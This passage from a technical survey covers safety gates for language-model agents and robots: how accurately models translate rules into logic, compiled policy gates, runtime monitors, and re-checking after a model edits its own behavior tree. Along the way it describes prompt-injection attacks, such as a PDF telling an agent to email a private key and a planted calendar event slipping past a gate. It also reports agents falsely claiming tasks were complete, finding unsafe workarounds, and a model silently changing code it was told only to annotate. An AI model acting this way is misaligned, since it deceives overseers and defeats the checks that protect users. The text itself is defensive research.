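*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in making language model agents safe. It reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language had the right meaning, and warns that a checker working from a wrong formula gives "false assurance".

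Both ends of that range come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms. Each description is paired with a correct version in PDDL, a standard language for telling planning software which facts hold at the start and which must hold at the end. A program compares the model's PDDL with the reference and accepts any version that describes the same problem.

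GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, wrote PDDL that a parser could read in 96.1 percent of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent matched the description. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34.2 percent after fine-tuning.

These figures are a weak guide to safety gates today. The models date from 2024, and the benchmark covers descriptions of a start state and a goal, not rules about what must never happen. Zuo and colleagues found that many errors came from adding object types that the given domain doesn't use, and accuracy rose sharply when they ignored these errors. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system using GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90 percent in the fourth. But this result measures only whether the plans worked, and a plan can work even if the translation has lost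 a prohibition.

Tests on temporal logic are closer to the problem. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were well-formed 93.7 percent of the time and had the right meaning 27.8 percent of the time. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 15 percent on the same test. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B got 38.5 percent right with a grammar and retrieved examples, up from 7.1 percent without them.

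Newer models do much better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software projects, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right 83 percent of the time, and the others ranged from 63 to 81 percent. The averages are rough because there were so few requirements, but the errors follow a pattern that matters for gates.

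The hardest requirement was a permission with exceptions: operators may override a system manually, except under two named conditions. Only 5 of the 30 formulas were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. A typical wrong formula had this form:

G (mode active and no exception → X override permitted)

This requires the system to permit the override when there is no exception. It doesn't forbid the override during an exception, even though the requirement was meant to do so. The same mistake in the sprayer's rule would turn "spraying → row clear" into "row clear → spraying", which would require the robot to spray whenever the row is clear and allow it to spray when someone is there.

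The next hardest requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered just one of the two roles. All the models correctly translated a longer requirement every time, which was to retry a failed connection until one of several things happens. A short rule about who may do what can be harder to translate than a long one with a regular structure. Taking the majority answer from several models would not have helped with the override, because most of them got it wrong.

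### Compiling a written policy into gates

A model that can misread a rule should read it once, in advance, rather than before every action. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that takes this approach for software agents in jobs such as customer service. Its rules are safety gates, although it doesn't use behavior trees. Each rule controls whether the agent may call a particular tool, such as the one that cancels a booking. A *precondition* blocks the call until a condition is true, and a *prohibition* blocks it while a condition is true.

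The compiler works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using only conditions from a list that a person has written. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects candidates that cannot work, then keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

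The gate enforces the rules without a language model and makes each decision in about three microseconds. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't open it by claiming that the user has agreed.

The static check in the third step catches rules that could never function. For example, a retail policy says that the agent must first authenticate the customer. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. The check removed those two tools from the rule. Other faulty candidates relied on information that the tool doesn't receive, or on a tool that doesn't exist. The check repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidates for an airline policy and 13 percent for the retail one. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off in a separate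 test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

Most of these checks run again whenever the gate loads a rule file, so they also cover rules that someone has edited by hand. But they look for deadlocks in only one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other forever.

Yu and colleagues measured the gate's effect by checking the agent's actions against a separate set of human-written rules. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's data changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent, and the retail agent's share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused many of its attempts. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, attacks succeeded in at most 3.6 percent of cases with the gate and in 7 to 70 percent without it.

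None of the static checks tests whether a rule means what its sentence means. Several wrong rules passed:

- *Too broad.* "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule against every change to such a booking. The policy does allow customers to move to another cabin on the same flights, and the gate refused some legitimate upgrades.
- *Too narrow.* A policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and an attacker's event got through.
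- *Reversed.* A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue.
- *Missing.* Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

Yu and colleagues found the reversed rule by replaying old conversations. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A developer could likewise replay a robot's logs through a new gate. But replaying logs finds only rules that block too much, because a rule that blocks too little looks the same as a good rule that rarely needed to block anything.

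Comparing two sets of rules also misses any mistake they share. The reference rules contained the same mistake about basic economy bookings, so the two sets agreed.

### When a model answers the condition

Even a correct rule depends on what the condition node returns. A battery check compares two numbers, but no simple sensor detects conditions like "the cup is empty" or "the area looks safe", so some designers use a model to evaluate them.

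In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o as a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Given a request, it writes a tree whose conditions are ordinary phrases such as "cup contains liquid". When a tick reaches a condition, the software sends the phrase and a picture from the robot's camera to GPT-4o, which must answer yes or no.

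They tested this on a real robot that cleared two cups from a café table, one with coffee in it and one empty. The robot was supposed to pour out any liquid before throwing a cup away. It chose the right branches in eight of ten trials. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook coffee stains in the empty cup for liquid, although a person could see from the picture that the cup was empty.

That mistake was harmless, since the robot only tried to pour out an empty cup. Mistaking a full cup for an empty one would have put coffee in the trash. This never happened, but ten correct answers rule out only error rates above 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one may well recognize the stains.

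Models can also be wrong about whether they have finished a task. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a small language model picks the robot's next step from a short list at each node, and may also report that the task is complete. The tree ignores that report and moves on only when separate code confirms the result. In 120 simulated manipulation runs, the model reported completion eight times. Seven of those reports were wrong, and the separate code blocked all seven.

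In this design, the gate's code does not rely on the model's assessment, but it needs reliable facts. Some of its checks read the simulator's internal state, such as an object's exact position. A real robot would have to get that position from a sensor, which can also be wrong.

### A 1 percent miss rate over many ticks

Suppose a camera model guards the workshop saw and misses a person in 1 percent of images. The tree ticks ten times a second, with a new image each time, and someone stands next to the saw for a minute. That makes 600 readings.

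Rechecking on every tick gives a faulty condition 600 chances to open the gate. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent, so the saw will almost certainly start while the person is there, run for a tick and then take half a second to stop.

A simple fix is to let the saw start only after three "clear" readings in a row, while a single "not clear" still stops it. The probability of three misses in a row is one in a million, and the chance that this happens at some point in the minute is about 0.06 percent.

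But suppose instead that the model always recognizes 99 people out of 100 and never recognizes the last one, who wears dark overalls and crouches behind the workbench. The miss rate per image is still 1 percent on average. These are the chances that the saw starts at some point during the visit:

| Rule for starting the saw | Every miss is independent | The model misses one person in 100 throughout |
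|---|---|---|
| one "clear" reading | 99.8% | 1% |
| three "clear" readings in a row | 0.06% | 1% |

In the last column, waiting for three readings gains nothing, and when the saw does start, it can run for the whole minute.

Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes, but it isn't safe to assume they are independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same light, and the same model interprets both. The two failures that Wake and colleagues report were the same mistake about the same kind of cup.

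Testers should therefore count visits rather than images. The 299 successes needed to support a 99 percent success rate have to come from visits by different people in varied conditions, because 299 images of one person provide very little evidence for that rate.

A model's processing time adds to the gate's delay. If the model takes two seconds to process an image, the person walking toward the saw covers another three meters.

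### Getting the rule right

The few rules that protect people are safest when written by someone who knows both the robot and temporal logic. But experts make mistakes too, as the basic economy rule shows. In an audit, Yu and colleagues also found that two of their handwritten retail rules missed violations.

Tested templates prevent some of these mistakes. A developer fills in a template such as "[action] only while [condition]", and software produces a formula whose direction and brackets experts have already checked. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2LTL, in which a language model only has to pick the template and fill in the blanks. The model can still pick "only if, at the start" instead of "only while", and a template can't determine whether "people present" includes someone behind a glass door. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list of basic statements like "people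 present", because poorly worded ones were among the most common errors in their test.

Someone who can't read formulas can still judge examples. If two translations of a sentence differ, a model checker can find a run that one allows and the other forbids, such as a visitor walking in on the cleaning robot. Hospital staff can then tell the software whether that run is acceptable. This method doesn't help when both translations contain the same mistake.

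### Getting the reading right

A second sensor of a different kind, such as a pressure mat around the saw, can detect people the camera misses. If the saw runs only when both sensors report "clear", and each misses 1 percent of people independently, together they miss 0.01 percent. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a power fault that freezes their last readings, the combined rate rises to about 0.1 percent. False alarms also add up, because either sensor can stop the saw.

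The gate should also fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action when it doesn't know the answer. This depends on how the designer phrases the condition. Suppose each condition returns success only if a recent reading confirms its statement:

| Latest reading | Gate: "area clear" | Gate: inverter above "person detected" |
|---|---|---|
| nobody there | saw may run | saw may run |
| somebody there | saw stops | saw stops |
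| no recent reading | saw stops | saw may run |

In the last row, "person detected" fails because there is no reading, and the inverter turns this failure into success, so a loose camera cable opens the gate. Similarly, in *NOMOS*, a precondition blocks the call when a fact is missing, but a prohibition lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorizations. One of Kelley's example agents confirms that a scene is clean when its object detector finds nothing. To use this check in a safety gate, the designer would first have to make sure that the detector was working and had a usable picture.

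The designer can test this part with a model checker by giving the reading a third value, "unknown", and proving that the saw never runs unless the reading is "clear".

Ordinary code can detect a missing or outdated reading, but a model's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable. Wake and Wagle let their model abstain. It abstained in 28 of 30 cases where no other option was valid, but chose the valid answer in only 17 of the 30 cases that had one. Failing closed also doesn't help when the camera model outputs "clear" with high confidence but someone is there.

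For that case, the designer can at least state the assumption precisely. The formal model then needs separate variables for the person and the reading, and a rule that connects them, such as "While someone is in the area, no three readings in a row are 'clear'." If the saw starts only after three "clear" readings, a checker can prove that the tree orders the saw to stop by the third reading after someone arrives and doesn't restart it while they are there. The assumption itself needs to be tested with real people in the workshop, including the one in dark overalls.

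## Does the guarantee survive when a model edits the tree?

Suppose a gate tests the right condition, its sensor works, and a model checker has proved that a drone never flies with less than 20 percent charge. Halfway through a mission, a language model changes the tree. The proof covered the states and transitions of the old tree, so it applies to the new one only if the edit left everything that matters to the gate unchanged.

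A one-word edit can invert a safety gate. *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SRDrone, in which a language model reviews a failed flight and proposes changes to the tree for the next attempt. The model may use only actions that the drone's hardware supports and nodes that the tree's syntax allows. One of the paper's sample edits is "Replace Sequence with Fallback", which lets the drone try another strategy when one fails. If this edit were applied to Sequence(battery, fly), the drone would fly only when the battery is low, even though the edited tree would satisfy both restrictions.

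An edit elsewhere in the tree can do the same damage. A new branch may contain a second, ungated "fly", or a new leaf may overwrite the blackboard entry that the gate reads. *LLM-HBT* (2025) describes a system that collects unsatisfied conditions from several robots' trees and has a language model add actions to resolve them. Like BTGenBot-2, such a system could try to "repair" a gate that is correctly blocking an action.

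Edits are still useful. SRDrone completed 96 percent of its tasks in real flights with corrections collected in simulation. A team that wants to keep allowing edits can verify the tree again after each one, confine edits to positions behind a gate, or enforce the gate outside the tree.

### Verifying again after each edit

The simplest method is to recheck every property on the edited tree while the old tree keeps running. Serbinowska and colleagues needed about five seconds to translate their largest artificial tree and check one CTL property, although trees with more variables can take much longer.

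The properties also have to make sense for the edited tree. The property that exposed the fault in Ingrand's drone controller required a particular landing node to be active when the battery was critical. If a model renames that node or adds another way to land, someone has to rewrite the property. A property about the drone itself, such as "the drone never flies to a waypoint on a critical battery", applies however the model rearranges the nodes.

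Changing the tree during a mission causes a further problem. A proof starts from the initial states of the model, usually with the robot at rest and the blackboard freshly set up. The new tree may take over in a very different state:

- The drone is flying, and the edit deletes the flying branch. The new tree has no node that can halt the flight, so it continues without a gate.
- The blackboard still contains "battery checked" from an hour ago, and the new tree relies on it.
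- A sequence with memory is running its second child, and its third child is a battery check. The edit removes the first two children. If the software keeps the stored position, the sequence resumes at the new second child, which comes after the check.

The software can avoid these faults by halting the old branch, waiting until the action has stopped, and clearing the stored positions and outdated entries. A drone in the air has to switch to the new tree while hovering, so the checker must include initial states in which the drone is hovering with any battery charge it might have left.

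*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also verifies its controllers again before each run, but to account for changes in the environment, such as a robot moving to a building with a different map. A language model writes these controllers as ordered lists of rules, not behavior trees. The model checker PRISM tests the current list on a model of the new environment. If the list fails, the system looks for another in its library, and if none passes, the language model writes a new one. If that fails too, the system postpones the run by default.

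Each requirement sets a probability threshold, such as reaching each goal at least 80 percent of the time. PRISM calculates a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and the system accepts a list only if the less favorable bound meets the requirement. In one example, a list had to visit two goals in the right order with a probability of at least 80 percent. On a new map, the first list reached only 79.3 percent, so the system rejected it and generated another, which reached 82.2 percent.

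The language model's lists passed about 90 percent of the time on grid maps it had not seen. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times as fast as having PRISM compute a new strategy. But passing only guarantees that a list meets the threshold, and the threshold for avoiding a moving obstacle was 70 percent, which is far too low for operating a saw.

A rule in these lists can permit several actions. PRISM then checks the worst choice among them, so if the list passes, any controller that keeps to the permitted actions meets the requirements on that map. Arya and colleagues fix the choice before they deploy a list, but by the same principle, edits that stay within verified limits need no new proof.

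### A protected position below the gate

In a behavior tree, a designer can set such limits by reserving a position for generated subtrees:

```
Reactive sequence
├── Condition: work area clear
└── Slot: generated subtree
```

The slot gets a tick only when the work area is clear. For every leaf that a model puts inside it, the guard formula has this form:

guard(leaf) = guard(slot) and (conditions inside the subtree)

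Because of the "and", nothing inside the subtree can remove the condition above it. The model may use fallbacks, parallel nodes and forced successes, and the subtree's leaves will still get ticks only when the area is clear. Even an inverted gate is harmless. If the model writes Fallback(area clear, run saw), the saw never starts, because ticks reach the fallback only when the area is clear, and the fallback then succeeds on its first child without running the second.

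The formula covers which leaves get ticks. For the gate to control the machine as well, the tree has to meet three conditions.

The sequence that contains the gate must be reactive. Suppose a designer writes a sequence with memory that checks the battery and then takes a photo. The photo takes less than one tick, so one check is enough. Later a model replaces the photo with a ten-minute flight. The gate is still in front of the action, but the tree does not check the battery again after takeoff. If a slot relies on gates at several levels, every sequence that contains one of those gates must be reactive. For example, a slot that replaced the charging flight in Ingrand's drone controller would not have been protected.

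The subtree must not write to anything the gate reads. Suppose the battery gate compares the charge with a minimum stored on the blackboard. The gate succeeds at 30 percent charge, and a leaf in the new subtree lowers the minimum from 20 to 5 percent. The gate then keeps succeeding until the charge drops below 5 percent.

Ordinary code can look for such conflicts. BehaVerify's input files list the variables each node reads and writes, but these lists may be incomplete. In Serbinowska and colleagues' grid drone example, the list for the goal check omits the goal's coordinates, although the condition uses them. A tool should therefore extract the variables from the condition itself and trace which other variables they depend on. It would still miss physical effects. For example, a subtree that turns the camera toward a wall can make "nobody in view" true without writing to the blackboard.

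Finally, every action must stop when the tree halts it. Suppose the subtree contains a "start conveyor" leaf that switches on a motor and immediately returns success. When someone enters the area, the gate fails, but the tree has no running action to halt, so the conveyor keeps moving. The leaf should return running while the conveyor moves, and switch off the motor when the tree halts it.

### What the rest of the tree expects from the slot

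A new subtree can also affect actions outside the slot. Suppose a reactive sequence checks the work area, runs a slot that clamps the board, and then starts the saw. The saw's guard formula includes "the slot succeeded". If the new subtree returns success without clamping anything, the saw cuts a loose board.

*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for safe replacement. A new subtree preserves the correctness of the whole tree if it succeeds and fails under the same conditions as the old one and guarantees at least as much. A designer can avoid much of the work of proving this for every generated subtree by adding a separate "board clamped" condition before the saw, so that safety doesn't depend on what the generated subtree returns.

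A model checker can then test the slot once for all future subtrees. The designer replaces the slot in the model with a single leaf that may start any combination of permitted actions, write any value to the permitted variables and return any result. The leaf must allow combinations because a parallel node can start several actions in one tick. If the gate property holds for this leaf, it holds for every subtree with the same permissions. Adding a skill to the list of permitted actions requires a new check.

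Telling the language model to stay inside the slot is not enough. In *DafnyPro* (2026), the model was supposed to add only annotations that help verify programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In one example, it also changed a line of the program from `b := a+1` to `b := a`, so a proof would have been about a different program. To catch such changes, DafnyPro uses a diff-checker that compares the model's output with the original code. For a behavior tree, the model can submit just the subtree, and ordinary code can insert it into a tree that the model has no permission to change.

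### Gates that grow from recorded failures

A designer can only put a slot behind a gate that someone has thought of. For software agents with access to files, commands and the internet, there are many possible dangers. *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds gates from the agents' own mistakes.

Software builds a "Gated Behavior Tree" from logs from OpenHands, a platform where agents edit code, run commands and browse websites inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. It divides the successful logs into short steps, such as inspecting a failing test and opening the file it refers to, then merges the steps from many logs into one large tree whose paths lead to completed tasks.

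Despite its name, this tree works differently from the ones described so far. The agent moves down it step by step instead of restarting from the root on every tick. At each node, the language model proposes what to do next, and software looks for the child that best matches the proposal. The model then carries out only that step.

The gates apply to individual tool calls within a step. Before the agent writes or deletes a file, starts a process, sends data over the network or reads a sensitive file, software checks the call against the global gates, which apply everywhere, and the node-local gates for the current node. The call goes ahead only if all of these gates allow it.

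The gates get most of their information directly from the sandbox: the type of call, the file path or network address, and up to four earlier high-risk calls from the same step. They don't use the language model's summaries, so an attacker can't open a gate by manipulating those summaries. But some gates use Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small language model, to assess the content of a file or message. Li and colleagues call these gates deterministic because the model's settings are fixed and it always outputs its most likely answer. This makes the answers repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

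New gates come from recorded violations:

1. The sandbox's monitors report that an agent has broken a rule, for example by writing outside its workspace.
2. Software replays the log and shortens it to the smallest series of calls that still causes the violation.
3. A language model writes a gate, as program code, to block calls of this kind.
4. Software tests the gate on recorded calls. The gate must reject all the unsafe ones it was written for, and at most 1 percent of the safe ones if it is global or 2 percent if it is node-local.

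The tree also changes when an agent fails at a task without breaking any rule. A language model looks for the earliest node where another choice might have helped, and software copies in a step from a similar task that succeeded. The edit may add nodes and gates but may never delete or relax a gate. A new node inherits all its parent's gates, much as a subtree in a slot inherits the gate above it. The software never merges a new step into a node that has its own gates, because two steps with similar descriptions may carry different risks. Before accepting an edit, the software replays earlier successes and violations.

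### From 14 violations to one

Li and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the agent. None of the logs used to build the tree came from this benchmark.

| System | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 14 | 2.8% |
| with global gates | 4 | 0.8% |
| with the tree and its local gates | 2 | 0.4% |
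| full system, after edits to the tree | 1 | 0.2% |

The tree guided the agent from start to finish in 86 percent of the tasks. For the other 14 percent, Li and colleagues claim only the protection that the global gates provide.

The global gates account for most of the improvement. The full system had two violations without its node-local gates and one with them, so the test provides almost no evidence about what those gates add. Even the difference between four violations and one could be chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. On 812 web tasks, violations fell from 28 to 7 with global gates and to 2 with the full system, so a real effect of the tree is more plausible. One reason may be that the agent attempted fewer high-risk calls. On the software problems, it averaged 4.9 per task with the full system and 6.2 with global gates alone.

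These rates count only what the sandbox's monitors detect. GPT-4o is also far less capable than current models, which may break different rules or find ways around the gates.

### What "stays rejected" covers

Li and colleagues' central safety rule is that once a gate has rejected a recorded unsafe call, every later version must reject it too. They tested this on 18,400 recorded contexts, each consisting of a call and the information the gates use. No version let any of these calls through again, even one without the regression tests, which replay old cases after each change.

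The rule covers only recorded unsafe calls. Suppose a gate blocks all deletions in a backup folder, and the records contain calls to delete two of its files. A revised gate that protects only those two files would satisfy the rule, but the agent could then delete a third. The ban on relaxing gates prevents this when the system edits the tree, but when the system updates a gate, the formal test compares the old and new versions only on the recorded unsafe calls.

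The short history can also omit a relevant earlier action. Suppose an agent reads a secret key, writes four temporary files and then sends the key to a stranger. A gate that blocks network calls after a sensitive read would allow the message, because its history contains only the four writes. A list of permitted addresses might still block it.

An agent can also bypass a node-local gate if two nodes lead to the same dangerous call and only one has the gate. It can then make the call from the other node unless a global gate stops it. An ungated retry in an ordinary behavior tree has the same fault.

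The paper's subtitle calls these policies "verifiable", meaning that people can inspect the tree and the code of the gates, and that software can rerun old cases after every change. Li and colleagues do not use a model checker to prove that the gates reject every unsafe call. For future work, they suggest adding temporal logic over the stream of events.

### The Command Gate theorem

The global gates work wherever the agent is in the tree because they check the tool calls themselves. If a designer puts all the essential gates at the tool calls, edits to the tree can't remove them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) sets out what such a design can guarantee.

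The Command Gate handles each action in three steps. The language model proposes an action from a finite list, with parameters of specified types. An ordinary program then evaluates a function σ(action, parameters, context), which returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes who the user is and where the data came from. If the result is "allow", trusted code translates the proposal into a real tool call.

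The theorem states that no sequence of outputs from the language model can cause an action that is not on the list or that σ denies. It has these premises:

- σ correctly implements the policy.
- σ is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result.
- σ does not use a language model.
- Every action passes through the gate.

An action can take effect only by passing through the gate, and the gate lets through only listed actions that σ allows. This is true however the model chose the action, so the theorem holds for any behavior tree and after any edit. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a PDF contains hidden instructions for a research assistant to email a private key to an attacker. The model may propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labeled "confidential".

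The last premise, which security engineers call complete mediation, is the hardest to satisfy. If the agent can run Python scripts, a script may send the email without using the gated email tool. On a robot, a leaf may open its own connection to the motor controller. A rule against this in the prompt or the programming guidelines is not enough, so the gate should be the only program with the password or network connection that the motor controller accepts. Whoever adds a new tool or motor has to make sure it has no connection that bypasses the gate.

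Complete mediation also covers only actions, but danger can arise without a new action. Suppose the gate allows "start saw" while the work area is empty, and someone walks in a minute later. The tree sends no further command, so the gate has nothing to check. On a robot, the gate therefore also has to act as a runtime monitor, with its own clock and sensors, and stop actions it has already allowed if they become unsafe.

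With that addition, a model checker can cover every possible tree in one proof. The checker's model leaves out the tree and lets any permitted command arrive at any time. If the checker proves that the saw never runs next to a person, except for the time it needs to stop, no edit to the tree can change that.

The theorem is about which actions the system authorizes. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user authorized to send emails can still send harmful ones. The gate also enforces the policy as written, including any mistakes in it.

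### When the gate's own rules change

Someone still has to write and update the rules of an external gate. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft them from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and records of attacks. They then use the solver Z3 to look for a case that the draft rules allow but a fixed security requirement forbids. If Z3 finds one, the language model revises the draft. Once the rules pass, an administrator reviews them, and the rules then stay fixed while the agent works.

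This approach also verifies after each edit, but it checks a small set of rules rather than a whole behavior tree. Z3 can cover every case because the rules use a finite set of fields, each with a finite number of values. The result covers only the listed security requirements.

ActGov also assumes that no action takes effect without passing its check. It only partly meets the ban on language models, because ordinary code makes the decision but a language model fills in some of the fields, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. If a field is wrong, the code may apply the rules correctly and still allow the attack.

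Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. On AgentDyn, the harder one, attacks succeeded in 3.6 to 11.1 percent of cases without a defense, depending on the model, and in 0.4 to 0.7 percent with ActGov. On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack. An attacker who knew how the language model fills in the fields might succeed more often than the attacks in these benchmarks did.

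### Inside or outside the tree

Where a gate sits determines what information it can use and what it can do when a check fails:

| | Gate in the tree | Gate outside the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the blackboard and the stage of the mission | the command, its parameters and the gate's own sensors |
| Actions covered | those behind it in the tree | all commands that pass through it |
| When it checks | when a tick reaches it | at each command, or continuously with its own clock |
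| When the check fails | the tree can choose a suitable alternative | it blocks or stops the action |
| After an edit to the tree | needs a new proof, unless the edit is in a protected slot | still works, unless the edit opens a route around it |

Suppose a delivery drone may release a parcel only at the customer's address. The tree stores the current order's address on its blackboard, so a condition before "release parcel" can compare that address with the drone's position. An external gate receives only the release command and the position. If the tree also sent the gate the address, a faulty edit could make it send the wrong one, so the gate has to get the address directly from the company's order system.

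An external gate can more easily prevent conflicts between separate controllers. If two robots share a workshop and each has its own tree, a gate in one tree may have no information about the other robot. An external gate that handles both robots' commands can stop one from driving into the space where the other is sawing.

A designer can use both kinds of gate and set the external limit slightly lower, so that the tree normally acts first. For example, the tree might send the drone to land at 25 percent charge, while the external gate blocks flights to waypoints when charge is below 20 percent. If an edit removes the tree's check, the external gate still blocks the flight, but it also needs a way to land the drone safely.

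The external gate must still allow landing, which limits how close to the motors it can be placed. The high-level commands "land" and "fly to waypoint" are easy to tell apart. A gate at the motors is harder to bypass, but it receives only rotor speeds, so it may be unable to distinguish the flight it should block from the landing it must allow.

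## What happens to the task when a gate blocks an action?

A gate only prevents actions. If it stops a delivery drone from landing, the drone is still carrying its parcel and its battery is running down. The designer therefore has to decide what the tree does next and check that this fallback works too.

A gate that blocks every action breaks no safety rule, but it also prevents the task from being completed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's computer commands before they run, calls such a verifier "trivially safe but useless". It recommends fixing a minimum level of safety and then letting through as many correct actions as possible. It also treats an unnecessary refusal as recoverable, which is reasonable when an agent can correct a command and send it again, but a drone in flight has less time to do this.

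### A drone with nowhere to land

Suppose the drone may land on a customer's pad only while the pad is clear. A language model writes this tree:

```
Retry until success
└── Reactive sequence
    ├── Condition: pad clear
    └── Action: land on pad
```

If a gate allows a drone to land only when the pad is clear, and someone has left a bicycle on the pad, the gate's condition fails. The retry node tries again on each tick, and the condition keeps failing. The drone obeys the rule by hovering, but eventually its battery runs out and it falls.

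The drone may never land, even if someone eventually moves the bicycle. A model checker can test this by considering only runs in which the pad is clear again and again: (G F pad clear) → F landed. The tree fails this check because the pad may never stay clear long enough. Suppose landing takes five ticks, but people keep crossing the pad, so it is never clear for more than four ticks at a time. Each time the drone starts its descent, the gate stops it, the drone climbs back to its waiting height, and the retry node starts over. If the model leaves out the battery, this can repeat forever.

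A fallback can supply a safe alternative:

```
Reactive fallback
├── Reactive sequence
│   ├── Condition: arrived less than 60 seconds ago
│   ├── Condition: pad clear
│   └── Action: land on pad
├── Reactive sequence
│   ├── Condition: arrived less than 60 seconds ago
│   └── Action: hover
└── Action: return to depot and land
```

The drone now waits up to a minute for the pad to become free, and returns to the depot if it doesn't. The fallback has to be reactive so that the drone detects when the pad is free. The timer must also keep running after the drone leaves, or the drone could turn around halfway to the depot.

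No single property separates a good tree from a bad one here. In this table, "landed" means on the ground at the pad or the depot:

| Property | Never takes off | Retry tree | Tree with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG (landing on pad gets a tick → pad clear) | holds | holds | holds |
| EF delivered | fails | holds | holds |
| (G pad clear) → F delivered | fails | holds | holds |
| AF landed | holds | fails | holds |

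The last property is the one to check together with the gate because it covers what happens after the gate blocks an action. It guarantees only a landing, since no tree can deliver a parcel to a pad that stays blocked.

The proof of AF landed also shows what the drone needs on arrival. If a minute of hovering uses 3 percent of the battery and the flight home uses 20 percent, the drone must arrive with more than 23 percent. The depot must also be free. If every landing place might stay blocked forever, no tree can guarantee that the drone both avoids occupied ground and eventually lands, so the last alternative should be a place that nobody can block, such as a fenced pad.

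### The verifier tax

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents in which the system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this the "verifier tax" and explain that the agents found other unsafe routes. They also warn that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

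That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 165 tasks three times with each of three agent designs. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. Only the third design gave the verifier explicit safety rules.

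| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures, but it did little to raise them.

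The 94 percent comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where almost no successful run was safe. Both can be true because a single violation made a run count as unsafe, and the verifier did little to prevent the most common violation. In all four settings, this was using details that the agent had invented instead of getting them from the customer or the database. The verifier could not reliably trace where a detail came from, and it was instructed to approve every tool that looks up a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a gate in ordinary code that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session, but they did not test one.

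After their verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the agent's last one anyway, so the verifier was not a strict gate. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and ending those runs instead would have changed the success rates by at most 0.3 percentage points. In each of the 28 runs, the verifier rejected the agent's proposals three times for the same reason, and the agent did not find a way around the problem.

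Runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded only slightly less often than runs with neither (18.7 percent compared with 21.3 percent). Runs with both succeeded 7.7 percent of the time. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and more tool errors, so these figures don't show how much the rejections themselves affected success.

Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" differently, to mean the overhead of the extra planning and checking. The designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens per task.

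### Four gates that raised success

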